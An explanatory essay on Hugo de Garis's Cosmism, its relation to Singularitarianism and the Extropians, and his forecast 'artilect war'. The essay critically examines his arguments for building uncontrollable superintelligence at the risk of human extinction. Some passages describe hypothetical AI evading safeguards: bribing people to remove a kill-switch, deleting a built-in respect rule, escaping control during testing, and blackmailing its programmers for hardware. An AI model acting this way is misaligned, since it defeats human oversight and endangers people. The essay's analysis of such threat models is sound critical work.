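# Cosmism and Singularitarianism: how they differ and why they are confused

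## The two labels and the people behind them

Cosmism and Singularitarianism are two positions on building machines far more intelligent than humans. Cosmism, as the Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis used the word, holds that humanity should build such machines even at the risk of human extinction. Singularitarianism grew around the forecast of a technological Singularity, a point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond what humans can foresee. Its activists wanted that event to go well for humans. Critics and encyclopedias often mention the two together. The acronym TESCREAL, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use for a group of seven ideologies, has a letter for each.

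The confusion starts because two people who both want superintelligence built, and who may even work on it in the same laboratory, can sound alike until someone asks about human survival. One may want humans to live on in the world superintelligence makes, while the other would build it whether or not humans survive.

At the end of his conference paper *The Artilect War* (2008), de Garis advertises the BBC television programme *Human V2.0*, in which he and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil discussed whether the rise of "artilects" would be good or bad for humanity. (Artilect, from "artificial intellect", is de Garis's word for a machine of godlike intelligence.) He describes Kurzweil as optimistic and himself as pessimistic. Yet in the same paper he reports that he is directing a four-year project in China, with a budget of 3 million yuan, to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved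 neural-network modules. Both men wanted the work to go on, though they expected different outcomes.

### Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and transhumanism

A superintelligence is an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field. Writers differ on what "far above" means. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs perhaps a million times faster, from a "strong" kind that differs in more than speed. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. De Garis compares hardware and expects artilects (artificial intellects) to process bits trillions of trillions of times faster than a brain does, though he concedes that somebody would still have to make the hardware intelligent. A superintelligence need not be a machine, since Vinge allowed that biology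 or close links between people and computers might raise human minds to the same level.

The intelligence explosion is the idea that a machine able to design better machines would start a runaway rise in intelligence. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument also requires that each gain make the next one easy enough to reach. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, observe that progress in a given technology tends to speed up and then level off.

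Good began his paper with a different kind of claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In his best-known line, he wrote that this machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Vinge quotes this condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the same passage in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) but stops just before the condition.

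Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Bostrom traces the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 wanted a name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself, with "man remaining man". Bostrom says transhumanism does not depend on superintelligence. He describes its agenda as making enhancement safely available to everyone, which already covers memory drugs, prosthetics and the genetic testing of embryos. He reports that transhumanists disagree about whether a singularity is likely. A person can therefore be a transhumanist without being a Singularitarian or a Cosmist, and a Cosmist who cares only that artilects come to exist needs no opinion on improving humans.

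### Five people

Hugo de Garis, who comes from Sydney, spent his research career in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China, evolving artificial neural networks in electronic hardware. His main text is the book *The Artilect War* (2005), which has the same title as the later conference paper.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, gave the Singularity its best-known formulation in his 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

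Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the idea of the Singularity with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and he thinks humans will be merging with machines by then.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He initially wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence and is now one of the best-known opponents of building it.

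Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with a doctorate in mathematics, helped organise the study of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), he used de Garis's word "Cosmism" for his own philosophy.

These five people had ties to one another. Goertzel told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that de Garis is a good friend and that they exchanged emails before they met. He also recalled that Yudkowsky gave a talk at his first AI company arguing that it should stop its work. The Singularity Institute nevertheless sponsored some of Goertzel's early AGI research.

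### The Extropian mailing lists

Many of these people came to know each other through the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists centred in California and named after "extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Max More, a philosopher who had moved to California from Britain, and his friend T. O. Morrow published fifty copies of the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) dates the movement's email list to 1991 and its website to 1996. Bostrom thinks that the list probably mattered more than the Extropians' conferences, and that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s.

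The extropians mailing list owes some of its later reputation to its members. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a guide to the archive, repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Being named there does not show how much a person wrote or believed. De Garis is not named, but his vocabulary did reach the mailing list. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) summarised an interview that de Garis had given to *Wired*, and explained that the Cosmists favoured machines which are "arguably our replacements". Finney, a regular on the mailing list, found the choice of terms "rather confusing".

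*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) lists unlimited lifespan and ever greater intelligence among the Extropians' aims. More expected people eventually to merge with their technology in a "posthuman synthesis", but he was guarded about the Singularity, writing that progress was leading there "in the eyes of some of us". The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Goertzel calls an Extropian hero, took a colder view. In 1993 he told the writer Mark Dery that it does not matter what people do, because they will be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

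Goertzel could not reconcile Moravec's detachment with the benevolence that More expected of posthumans, and he called this contradiction both the core weakness of Extropianism and a primary source of its energy. He acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate in that interview. Even so, the movement included both attitudes before Finney told its members about Cosmists. An outsider who read the list only for the gist could easily have missed that only some of its heroes cared whether humans were left behind.

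Subscribers were also divided, along different lines, over how far future minds could surpass humans. Goertzel remembers that most expected humans with some upgrades to stay in charge. A minority, including him and Yudkowsky, thought physics allowed minds so advanced that humans would look like amoebas beside them. Goertzel, estimating decades later, puts this minority at perhaps a tenth of subscribers. A separate list grew out of it called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", for people whom no idea about the future could shock. De Garis agreed with the minority about scale, and Goertzel quotes him on how much intelligence might fit into a grain of sand. But Yudkowsky believed at the time that he knew how to build a superintelligence that would be good to humans, while de Garis has never offered any such assurance.

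The list also combined transhumanism with a particular politics. Most Extropians were radical libertarians. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (1997), Bostrom told a fellow subscriber that extropianism adds a belief in something like anarcho-capitalism to transhumanism, so every extropian is a transhumanist but not the other way round. Max More later softened that element. Goertzel, who described himself as an anarcho-socialist, disliked the politics but stayed because there was nowhere else to discuss these ideas.

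Some writers make large claims for the list's influence. More, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, says that most of current transhumanism grew from the Extropians, and Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traces effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and modern AI philosophy to the same source. More is not a neutral source on the importance of his own movement. Still, the common origin explains much of the shared vocabulary, which people went on to use for quite different ends.

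### Chronology

- 1965: Good publishes the argument for an intelligence explosion.
- 1988: More and Morrow launch *Extropy* magazine.
- 1991: The Extropian email list begins, and the Extropian Mark Plus defines a "Singularitarian" as one who believes in the concept of a Singularity.
- 1993: Vinge presents his essay at the NASA symposium.
- 1994: The Extropians hold their first conference, in Sunnyvale, California.
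- 1997: De Garis explains Cosmists and Terrans (his word for those who oppose building artilects) to *Wired*.
- 2000: Yudkowsky writes *The Singularitarian Principles* and co-founds the Singularity Institute.
- 2001: De Garis completes a second version of *The Artilect War*, still in draft.
- 2005: De Garis and Kurzweil both publish their main books.
- 2008: De Garis's paper appears in the proceedings of the first AGI conference, with Goertzel as one of the editors.
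- 2010: Goertzel publishes *A Cosmist Manifesto*.
- 2023: Gebru and Torres bring the acronym TESCREAL into public debate.
- 2024: Kurzweil reaffirms his dates of 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer*.
- 2026: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declares in July that the singularity is under way.

### Four kinds of claim

Someone who talks about superintelligence may be making a forecast, expressing a value judgement, proposing a programme or declaring an identity. Much of the confusion over the two labels comes from mistaking one of these for another.

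Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast that could still prove right.

Forecasting that something will happen does not imply a value judgement about whether it would be good or bad. Vinge is the clearest example, because he was confident that the Singularity would come if it was possible, yet he named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result and admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away.

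A programme is a plan for what people should do. Yudkowsky had one around 2000, which was to write a moderately intelligent program that could modify its own code and let it make itself smarter. Good's opening sentence, on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, is nearly a programme too. People may follow a programme without approving of the outcome, because they may join a race only to keep someone else from winning it. Vinge expected governments to do this, since he thought a ban on such machines would merely ensure that someone else got them first.

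"Extropian" was an identity, a name that people took for themselves, since More's principles set out what "those calling themselves" Extropians had in common. It is less clear whether "Cosmist" is one. De Garis usually ends his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out. He reports that the answers fall somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60, and he calls this the Cosmist/Terran split. But a listener who votes yes has only given an opinion on one question after one lecture, and de Garis himself notes that most people, like him, are "highly ambivalent" about it. His figures are some evidence of how audiences judge the risk when he asks them, but very little evidence that half of humanity, or even half the room, is Cosmist in the way that More's readers were Extropian.

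The meaning of "Singularitarian" has also shifted between these kinds of claim. In 1991 people could be called Singularitarians for a forecast alone, but within a decade Yudkowsky was using the word for people with a programme.

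## De Garis's case for building artilects

De Garis's label "Cosmist" has changed less than his label for the opposing side. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, De Garis (1990) applied "Cosmist" to people who would give artilects "freedom to evolve as they wish". He wrote the article in May 1989, eight years before *Wired* interviewed him, and his magazine cover story from the summer of 1989 also has "artilect" in its title. He called the other side "Terras" or "Terrestrialists". By the time Finney reported on the *Wired* interview in August 1997, the name had changed to "Terrans".

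In 1989, de Garis based the name on the machines, because he thought artilects would soon outgrow "this provincial little planet" and move into the cosmos. In the 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, he instead based it on their human supporters, who have a cosmic outlook, unlike the earthbound Terrans. He admits there that he picked labels that favour his own side, since "there is power in labels".

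### Accepting the risk of extinction

The 2001 draft defines a Cosmist as "someone in favor of building artilects". De Garis argues that anyone who wants artilects accepts the risk that humanity dies out, because artilects might come to regard humans as a pest and could easily exterminate them, and nobody could be sure beforehand that they would not. He calls this consequence "inherent in the nature of the situation", and the draft's glossary includes acceptance of the risk in its definition of "Cosmist". The 2008 paper defines Cosmists only as people in favour of building artilects, but the question on which de Garis's audiences vote still mentions the risk.

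Under de Garis's definition of an artilect, nobody can favour building artilects and avoid the risk by insisting on safe ones. In 1989 he wrote that an artilect is by definition beyond human control, and that a machine that docilely obeys people is not an artilect as he conceives it. Anyone who holds to Good's condition that the machine be docile therefore wants a different machine from the one de Garis's Cosmists want, even if both groups call their machine superintelligent.

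De Garis's Cosmist accepts the risk of human extinction without wanting it to happen. De Garis says that human extinction would be the worst calamity in history. His Cosmist thinks that never building artilects would be even worse, a "cosmic tragedy", and so does not make human survival a condition of building them.

### From neurons to asteroids

De Garis expects artilects to outdo the brain by factors with 24 or even 36 zeros. He gets these numbers by counting components and multiplying by the speed at which they switch. These are the figures that de Garis gives in the 2008 paper:

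| | Components and speed | Bits per second | Ratio to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ synapses (connections) each × 10 bits per second | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Handheld artilect | 10²⁴ atoms, one bit per atom, one switch per femtosecond | about 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | the same technology, kilometres across | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |

The handheld machine depends on Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every year or two. De Garis extended the trend until a single atom stored one bit, which he expected by about 2020. An object the size of an apple holds roughly 10²⁴ atoms. If each can flip between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second, the total is 10³⁹ flips per second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰. The asteroid-sized machine scales this up to an object about a kilometre across, which is ten thousand times as wide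 as an apple and has 10¹² times the volume.

Heat would normally rule out a solid block of such circuitry. A common type of logic gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so it loses information, and in the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer found that destroying information releases heat. De Garis therefore assumes reversible computing, in which every gate has as many outputs as inputs, so the machine loses no information and in principle need not heat up. He concludes that such a computer could be any size. But reversible circuits generally get close to producing no heat by running slowly, and de Garis wants his to switch every femtosecond.

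In the 2001 draft, the asteroid had 10⁴⁰ atoms and flipped 10⁵⁵ bits per second, a thousand times the later figure. Computers that store one bit per atom also had not arrived by 2020. Neither point weakens the argument much, because its estimates leave a margin of many orders of magnitude. The problem is the inference from flipping bits to thinking.

### Switching speed and intelligence

In the introduction to the 2008 paper, de Garis promises to prove that artilects will have mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level, but he derives a rate of bit flips instead. He concedes that the two are different. The top supercomputers of 2008 ran at close to 10¹⁶ bits per second, which by his count was level with the brain, yet they were "far from being intelligent by human standards".

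De Garis had already learned something similar in his own laboratory. In 1993 he announced that he would build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. The machine that the engineer Michael Korkin eventually built for him could handle about 75 million neurons and updated some 130 billion cells (the units of its simulated circuitry) every second. In early 2001 the team was using it to evolve small circuits for tasks such as detecting whether a line was moving up or down. Some circuits did not evolve, and de Garis admitted that he still had no artificial brain.

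Colleagues had accused de Garis of assuming that enough memory and speed would produce intelligence by themselves. He names one critic, the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that an intelligent, conscious machine needs more than massive computation. De Garis says Penrose may be right, but replies that nature assembles molecules into an intelligent, conscious being in every pregnancy, so it is possible, and scientists who copy nature closely enough will eventually do the same. He expects molecular-scale tools to show how the brain works, and brain builders to then apply the findings directly to their machines.

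This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that people could make a thinking thing out of matter, but it supports much less than he claims, because the minds known to be possible are no greater than human ones. For anything beyond that, de Garis relies on an "intelligence theory" that nobody has yet discovered. To develop it, researchers would compare ordinary brains with Einstein's, find the features that go with higher intelligence, plot those features against intelligence and extend the line. A line fitted to the narrow range of human differences is poor evidence about a point 24 orders of magnitude away. IQ scores also only rank people against one another, so "a trillion times smarter" has no clear meaning on that scale.

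Speed at least has a clear meaning. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, and de Garis calculates that a machine with merely human ability could finish four years of doctoral work in about 30 seconds. Vinge calls this weak superhumanity, and it would already be formidable. Estimates of larger advantages depend heavily on what one counts. Elsewhere in the 2001 draft, de Garis supposes that simulating one neuron takes a trillion bits, so an asteroid could hold 10¹⁸ human brains. If each ran a million times faster than a biological brain, the total advantage would be 10²⁴. Counting raw bit flips instead gives the same asteroid an advantage of 10³⁹. He allows that a trillion bits per neuron may be too many, but his two methods still differ by a factor of 10¹⁵.

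He adds that quantum computing would make all these numbers far too small, since a register of N quantum bits can be in a superposition of 2ᴺ states. But a measurement returns only one result, so a quantum computer's advantage depends on the problem.

Even if artilects are possible, de Garis still has to argue that humans should build them. He ends his technical chapter with the reminder that "Can does not imply ought".

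### Three arguments for building artilects

De Garis gives six arguments for Cosmism, starting with the one he finds strongest. He calls the last two, economic and military momentum, "passive" because they would have their effect whether or not any Cosmist argued for them. The fourth, on human striving, belongs with those two because it also concludes that people will build artilects. The other three address whether people should build them.

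De Garis's "big picture" argument compares a human life of some 80 years with a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. He assumes that anything so small and brief is insignificant. Artilects could be immortal, travel among the stars and understand far more of the universe, so they could matter on a cosmic scale as humans cannot. He concludes that humanity should build them even at the risk of its own extinction, which on this view would be no great loss.

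But if importance depends on size, the same standard applies to artilects, and even an asteroid-sized machine is a speck among a trillion trillion stars. De Garis writes that the universe would be indifferent to the end of the human race, but it would be equally indifferent to the absence of artilects. A Cosmist can argue instead that understanding the universe is valuable and that artilects would understand more of it. That is a better argument, though it gives human understanding some value too. It also conflicts with de Garis's belief that "a zillion" other civilisations have almost certainly evolved and built artilects. He suggests that humans see no sign of these artilects because they find humans too primitive to bother with. If he is right, the universe already has plenty of artilects, and Earth's failure to add another would hardly be a cosmic tragedy.

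His second argument is that Cosmism could serve as a "scientific religion". Because nearly every human culture has invented gods, he infers that most people have a religious hunger. He finds traditional faiths incompatible with science, but he thinks Cosmism could satisfy that hunger with awe at something humans could really build, which gives scientifically minded people a reason to adopt it.

If true, these premises show that Cosmism would be satisfying. De Garis calls religion a psychological crutch and does not treat the comfort of believing in life after death as a reason to believe in it, so he should not treat comfort as a reason to build artilects either. His examples of awe also require no artilect. He describes staring at large colour photographs of galaxies, and he imagines a future viewer that fills a living room with the spiral of Andromeda. He expects the new religion to produce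 fanatics, as he thinks the old ones did, which is a harm to weigh against the comfort.

His third argument, which he makes with the most feeling, is that artilects would be gods and that humans could build them. An artilect would redesign itself and use matter however it chose. De Garis also tries to calculate how fast it would learn. By his estimate, ten billion people double human knowledge in ten years, using about 10³⁵ bit flips. An asteroid-sized artilect with 10⁵⁵ flips per second could do as much 10²⁰ times every second. He argues that humans should devote themselves to making such a being because it would be worthy of worship and they are capable of building it.

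People have worshipped their gods for goodness as well as for power and knowledge. De Garis does not include goodness among the artilect's godlike qualities, and he warns that artilects might kill humans as casually as humans swat mosquitoes. A Terran can accept that an artilect would have every power he describes and reply that the more powerful a thing is, the more its character matters. De Garis also expects artilects to be conscious, but he concedes that Penrose may be right to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness. An unconscious artilect could flip its 10⁵⁵ bits a second without enjoying or caring about any of it. De Garis comes closest to answering these objections when he speaks of building an artilect as though it were his own child. Parents do hope that their children will outlive and outdo them, but few would knowingly have a child who might kill everyone else's children.

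### Three arguments that someone will build them

De Garis traces human striving to evolution. He argues that apes and humans who explored their surroundings learned faster and survived more often, so curiosity is now in the genes. Once people are rich and bored, he predicts, they will look for a challenge worthy of their skills and build artilects for the same reason Hillary climbed Everest. In the 2008 paper he calls this inevitable "because we will choose to do it".

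Evolution also gave people a strong wish to stay alive. De Garis himself counts the fear of extermination among the strongest human emotions and expects it to drive the Terrans. His audience votes are also hard to reconcile with inevitability. If refusing to build artilects ran against human nature, he would have to explain why about half of his listeners refuse.

De Garis's economic argument starts with consumer demand, as he predicted in 2001 that people would want conversational computers, which he called "talkies", along with robots that clean the house and machines that teach children at their own pace. Each model would be a little smarter than the last. He argued that once millions of people earned their living from this industry and its leaders had devoted their lives to it, hardly anyone would be able to stop it.

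Demand for better household robots is not demand for artilects, though. A customer who wants the floor swept does not need a machine beyond human control, and a company would have no market if artilects wiped out humanity. De Garis recognises the difference, since he thinks humanity can benefit from useful machines for another 30 or 40 years before it must decide about artilects. He argues that "creeping cosmism" will lead from one to the other. Nearly every institution will want its computers slightly smarter to solve some problem, so nobody will ever face a single decision to build an artilect. This is the most persuasive form of the argument because it would work even if there were no Cosmists. But de Garis expects an incident or crisis to stop this creep eventually.

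In 1989 de Garis was already making the military argument that, as long as no world state could enforce a ban, each military power would fund the research for fear that the "other side" was creating smarter soldier robots. By 2001 he had named the rivals as the United States and China. He added that governments would protect their weapons laboratories even if most of their citizens opposed the work. Vinge had made much the same argument about bans.

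However, generals want weapons that follow orders, and nobody can command an artilect in de Garis's sense. A defence ministry that built one would gain no advantage over its rival, because it would have created a third party stronger than both. Rivalry therefore gives each side a reason to build capable, obedient machines but stop short of artilects. The danger is that one side goes too far, since neither knows exactly where the line is and each fears that the other is closer to it. In 1989 de Garis concluded that the artilect question was by itself a very strong motive for setting up a skeleton world government, a conclusion his later Cosmists would not welcome.

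A Terran can accept all three of these arguments and still oppose building artilects. People who fear artilects have more reason to organise if they learn that someone will build them unless others step in. To become a Cosmist, a person has to think that artilects are worth the risk, and de Garis explains why he thinks so by telling a story.

### The visitor and the bacteria

De Garis asks the reader to imagine being an alien with godlike technology who reaches Earth three billion years ago and finds only single-celled bacteria. The alien alters the DNA of every bacterium so that their descendants can never evolve into multicellular creatures. As a result, there will be no plants or animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis expects the reader to consider this a tragedy, although the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria". He then asks what artilects might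 produce as their equivalent of the Ninth. He thinks humans cannot know, just as a mouse cannot study general relativity.

People who answer yes to the story's question accept that the world can lose something of great value before anyone exists who could miss it, even if no creature alive at the time could appreciate what is lost. A Terran who thinks that only the survival of existing species matters must therefore give up either that principle or the verdict on the visitor. Some readers will give up the verdict, because they think that a tragedy needs a victim and that beings who never come to exist are not victims. Philosophers who study the ethics of creating new lives disagree about whether this is right, and the story has no force for those who think it is.

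Even for readers who share de Garis's verdict, bacteria are a poor stand-in for people. Bacteria have no interests or projects and do not dread death, so the animals that ate them wronged nobody. The only thing at stake in the visitor's choice is the future it would prevent, whereas the decision to build artilects also involves the lives of billions of people who want to go on living. Preferring a world with Beethoven to a world of bacteria therefore does not commit someone to any view on whether people should be replaced by something better.

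The bacteria also survived. Larger creatures ate them in vast numbers, but bacteria are still everywhere, including inside the larger creatures. In the history de Garis appeals to, new forms of life arose beside the old, so that history does not support the idea that a higher form is worth the extinction of the one before.

His readers are also biased. Humans are the later beings here and exist only because no such visitor came, so they are naturally glad that none did. Artilects might be just as glad that humanity ended. Neither reaction shows what the earlier beings ought to have accepted. People deciding about artilects are in the position of the bacteria, except that they can understand what they stand to lose. De Garis asks them to weigh that loss against a gain that, by his own account, nobody can describe.

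The visitor's interference is also permanent, whereas a ban on artilects need not be. In 1989 de Garis asked whether a moratorium should "remain in force forever", and the bacteria story is a fair reason to say no. But it is no reason not to wait until people understand the risk better, because artilects that arrive a thousand years late would still have billions of years ahead of them.

### A trillion trillion humans

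In the 2001 draft, de Garis describes Cosmists who consider one artilect "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. The first chapter seems to attribute this view to Cosmists in general, while a later chapter attributes it to "diehard" ones. He never derives the number, but it matches his 2008 figures, in which a handheld artilect processes a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times as many bits per second as a human brain. The idea may be that value rises in proportion to processing.

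That idea has the strange implication that a 2008 supercomputer, at nearly 10¹⁶ bits per second, was worth nearly as much as a person, and that scrapping it would have been nearly as bad as killing someone. De Garis thought such machines were far from intelligent. He could answer that processing has value only in an intelligent or conscious being, but then the value comes from the intelligence or consciousness, and nobody has shown that an artilect would have 10²⁴ times as much of either.

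If one artilect is worth 10²⁴ people, risk also stops mattering. Roughly 10¹⁰ people are alive, so all of humanity is worth 10⁻¹⁴ of an artilect. A plan certain to kill everyone would be justified as long as it had a better than one in a hundred trillion chance of producing a single artilect. Somebody who accepted this would not need to ask whether artilects might turn on humans, since the answer could hardly affect the decision.

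De Garis does not accept how the diehards weigh human lives against artilects. He says he is not the "misanthropic, fanatical type of Cosmist" who could calmly declare "I would sacrifice a billion human lives for one advanced artilect". The diehards would sacrifice a quadrillion times as many, so he must value human lives in a way that their comparison leaves out.

A more moderate Cosmist could say that artilects would have great value, perhaps more than humanity has, and that this justifies some risk. That position is much easier to defend, but it depends on how large the risk is. De Garis gives no figure, saying only that the chance of extermination "may be remote" and that nobody can exclude it. The people who vote at the end of his talks therefore don't know how large a risk they are judging.

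### Publicly Terran, privately Cosmist

In the 2001 draft of his book, de Garis describes himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. For about ten years he presented both sides evenly, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking humanity to choose while he refused to. He then chose Cosmism, though not "100%". He writes of lying awake in awe at what artilects could do, and of waking hours later from a recurring nightmare in which they kill his descendants as vermin. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz. He says he would be proud to die as the father of the artificial brain, but is horrified that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath", his word for the death of billions.

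De Garis thinks a pure Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work. He published a warning because he wanted humanity to have the chance to stop the Cosmists before they had gone too far, if most people chose to. Researchers see what is coming decades before the public does, and he compares them with the physicists who built nuclear weapons, too many of whom had qualms only after the bombs had fallen. He continued his own research. He expected near-human AI to take decades and to free people from dull and dangerous work along the way, and he believed that others would succeed even if he failed.

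The charge of hypocrisy is not quite fair, since someone can badly want a thing and still think the people it endangers are entitled to refuse it. But his warning also promoted Cosmism. De Garis hoped to be the "dream's prophet" and to inspire later generations of Cosmists, and he wanted a Hollywood film on the theme. He had campaigned for men's liberation in the European media in the 1980s, and he says this showed him he could push a new ideology. He also tried to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects. According to de Garis, Singer replied that he was unsure where to place him between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

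De Garis cites votes taken at his talks as evidence that most people are as torn as he is. He had expected about one listener in ten to choose Cosmism. When the first vote split evenly, he suspected that the ideas were so new that people were answering almost at random, so he made the horrors more vivid in later talks. The split did not change, and he gradually concluded that the question divides each person inwardly. But random answers would also keep the vote nearly even however he changed the talk, so he had not ruled out his first suspicion. The listeners who told him afterwards that they felt the same conflict are better evidence, though he does not say how many there were.

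The question that tortures him most is whether he would continue if he were certain that it would cause billions of deaths. The "cold Cosmist side" of him would push ahead because it sees humanity as a speck in an indifferent universe. As a human being, he finds the idea repulsive. He does not choose between these answers, and says he will have to learn to live with the dilemma. His definition of a Cosmist does not settle the matter, because it requires accepting a risk, while his question assumes that the deaths are certain.

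## Terrans, Cyborgs and the war de Garis predicts

The war that deeply worries de Garis is one between humans over whether to build artilects. In his 2001 draft, he distinguishes this "artilect war" from a "species dominance war", in which humans would fight the artilects themselves and would have no chance of winning.

The artilect war is a forecast, whereas Cosmism is a judgement about what is worth risking to build artilects. A person can accept either without the other. Goertzel shares de Garis's vision of humanity as a stepping stone to artilects but expects them to arrive peacefully, and de Garis identifies this optimism as their point of disagreement. A Terran could likewise expect governments to agree on a ban and keep to it without violence. Someone with no opinion about artilects could still predict that the two camps will fight.

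In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) thought that twenty-first-century politics would probably center on which species should be dominant, and he called for a world conference to debate the question.

### The Terran case

The Terrans in de Garis's scenario oppose artilects because they will accept no risk of human extermination. They tolerate useful robots but want a legal limit on machine intelligence.

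The Terrans' main argument is that nobody can predict how an artilect would treat people. De Garis bases it on his working method, "evolutionary engineering", in which a program makes random changes to a circuit, tests the results, keeps the best and repeats. The engineer learns that a circuit works without learning how. De Garis usually did not try to find out, because analysing one circuit would be tedious and would hardly help him design the next. He thinks engineers will have to build artilects this way, since the brain has about a quadrillion connections and nobody could plan them all. The Terrans would answer that even testing a machine before selling it is risky, because a machine of at least human intelligence might escape control during the test.

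Several of de Garis's correspondents proposed safeguards. One wanted a bomb inside every artilect. De Garis replied that a clever machine would bribe someone to remove it, perhaps with a cure for cancer, and that people might lose too much by destroying a whole network. Another suggested building in respect for humanity, much as the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov did with his laws of robotics. De Garis answered that further mutations would change the circuits that held the rule, and that a smart enough artilect could delete it. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) reports that he later used the unpredictability argument against the Singularity Institute and added that Terran politicians would not accept its assurances with so much at stake.

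Unpredictable behaviour need not be hostile, so this argument cannot show that artilects would kill anyone. But if the Cosmists call the risk acceptable, the Terrans can ask how they measured it, and de Garis expects the Cosmists to have no answer.

The Terrans also complain that Cosmists gamble with other people's lives. Moving the experiments to a distant planet would not remove the risk, because artilects could come back. Describing how magnificent artilects would be does not answer the complaint, since the Terrans object to having the choice made for them. Cosmists could reply that a ban imposes on them too, but they would lose much less by giving up their dream than other people would by being killed for it.

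De Garis also counts fear of the unfamiliar among the strongest Terran arguments, though he considers it less rational than the wish to preserve the species. He thinks humans evolved this fear, and his Terrans say it hardly matters whether it is justified, because it makes billions of people worse off and a ban would relieve them. But he suspects that the same instinct contributes to racism, which is a good reason not to base policy on it alone.

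### The Cyborgs

Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding artificial parts to their own brains. Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* calls them "Cyborgists" and describes a war in which the Terrans fight both them and the Cosmists. In the 2001 draft, de Garis describes them either as a third group or as a branch of the Cosmists. Cosmists and Cyborgs both want artilects to exist, but Cosmists would stay human and build them, while Cyborgs want to experience being one. Some Cyborgs also hope that war can be avoided if everyone converts, which de Garis calls naive because people would convert at different rates.

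De Garis doubts that the Terrans would see much difference between a Cyborg and an artilect. By his usual count of bit flips, even a cubic millimetre of artificial brain, which a doctor could inject, would have billions of trillions of times the processing power of the brain around it. He imagines a mother who has this done to her newborn, and he thinks she has in effect killed the child, because almost none of its thinking would still be human. Here he again treats processing as thought, and he leaves open whether the added circuitry would serve the child's own feelings and aims or replace them.

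In de Garis's scenario, Cyborgs make the war more likely because they could look exactly like other people. Terrans who cannot tell who has an implant become more suspicious of everyone, and he writes in the 2008 paper that seeing more Cyborgs in daily life would lead the Terrans to attack sooner.

### From household robots to a first strike

The 2008 paper gives the shorter version of how the war begins:

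1. Companies sell household robots that become smarter every year, and the artificial-brain industry grows into the largest in the world.
2. Owners notice that the robots are catching up with them and ask whether there should be a limit.
3. Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg political parties form, and the debate becomes hostile.
4. Extremists burn robot factories and assassinate the heads of the companies.
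5. The Terrans seize the world government in a coup and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, planning for millions of deaths.
6. The Cosmists, who have followed the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves, strike back at once.

Midway through the scenario in de Garis's 2001 draft, accidents lead to a cap on machine intelligence. A household robot might poison its owner's drinks, or a network of machines might blackmail its programmers for better hardware. After enough such incidents, the United Nations tries to impose the cap. Some countries refuse at first. De Garis suggests Japan as an example, since it might be unable to afford losing its robot industry to Korea or China. Embargoes and further accidents eventually persuade every government to accept the cap. The police then spy on suspected Cosmists at home, and the Cosmists go underground.

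The Terrans strike first because they could defeat human Cosmists but not artilects, so their position worsens with every year they wait. The Cosmists see this too and prepare for an attack, which gives the Terrans even more reason to hurry and can lead to war even when neither side wants one.

The Terrans justify their attack as killing a few million people to save billions, but that justification fails if de Garis is right that the war would kill billions anyway. He replies that humanity is more likely to survive a human war than an artilect's decision to exterminate it. That would be a reason to fight if the extermination were certain, but the Terrans are trying to prevent a risk of unknown size. A world war with the weapons he imagines might also end the species, so people who insist on zero risk cannot choose it either. Anyone on either side who believed his forecast would have a strong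 reason to negotiate.

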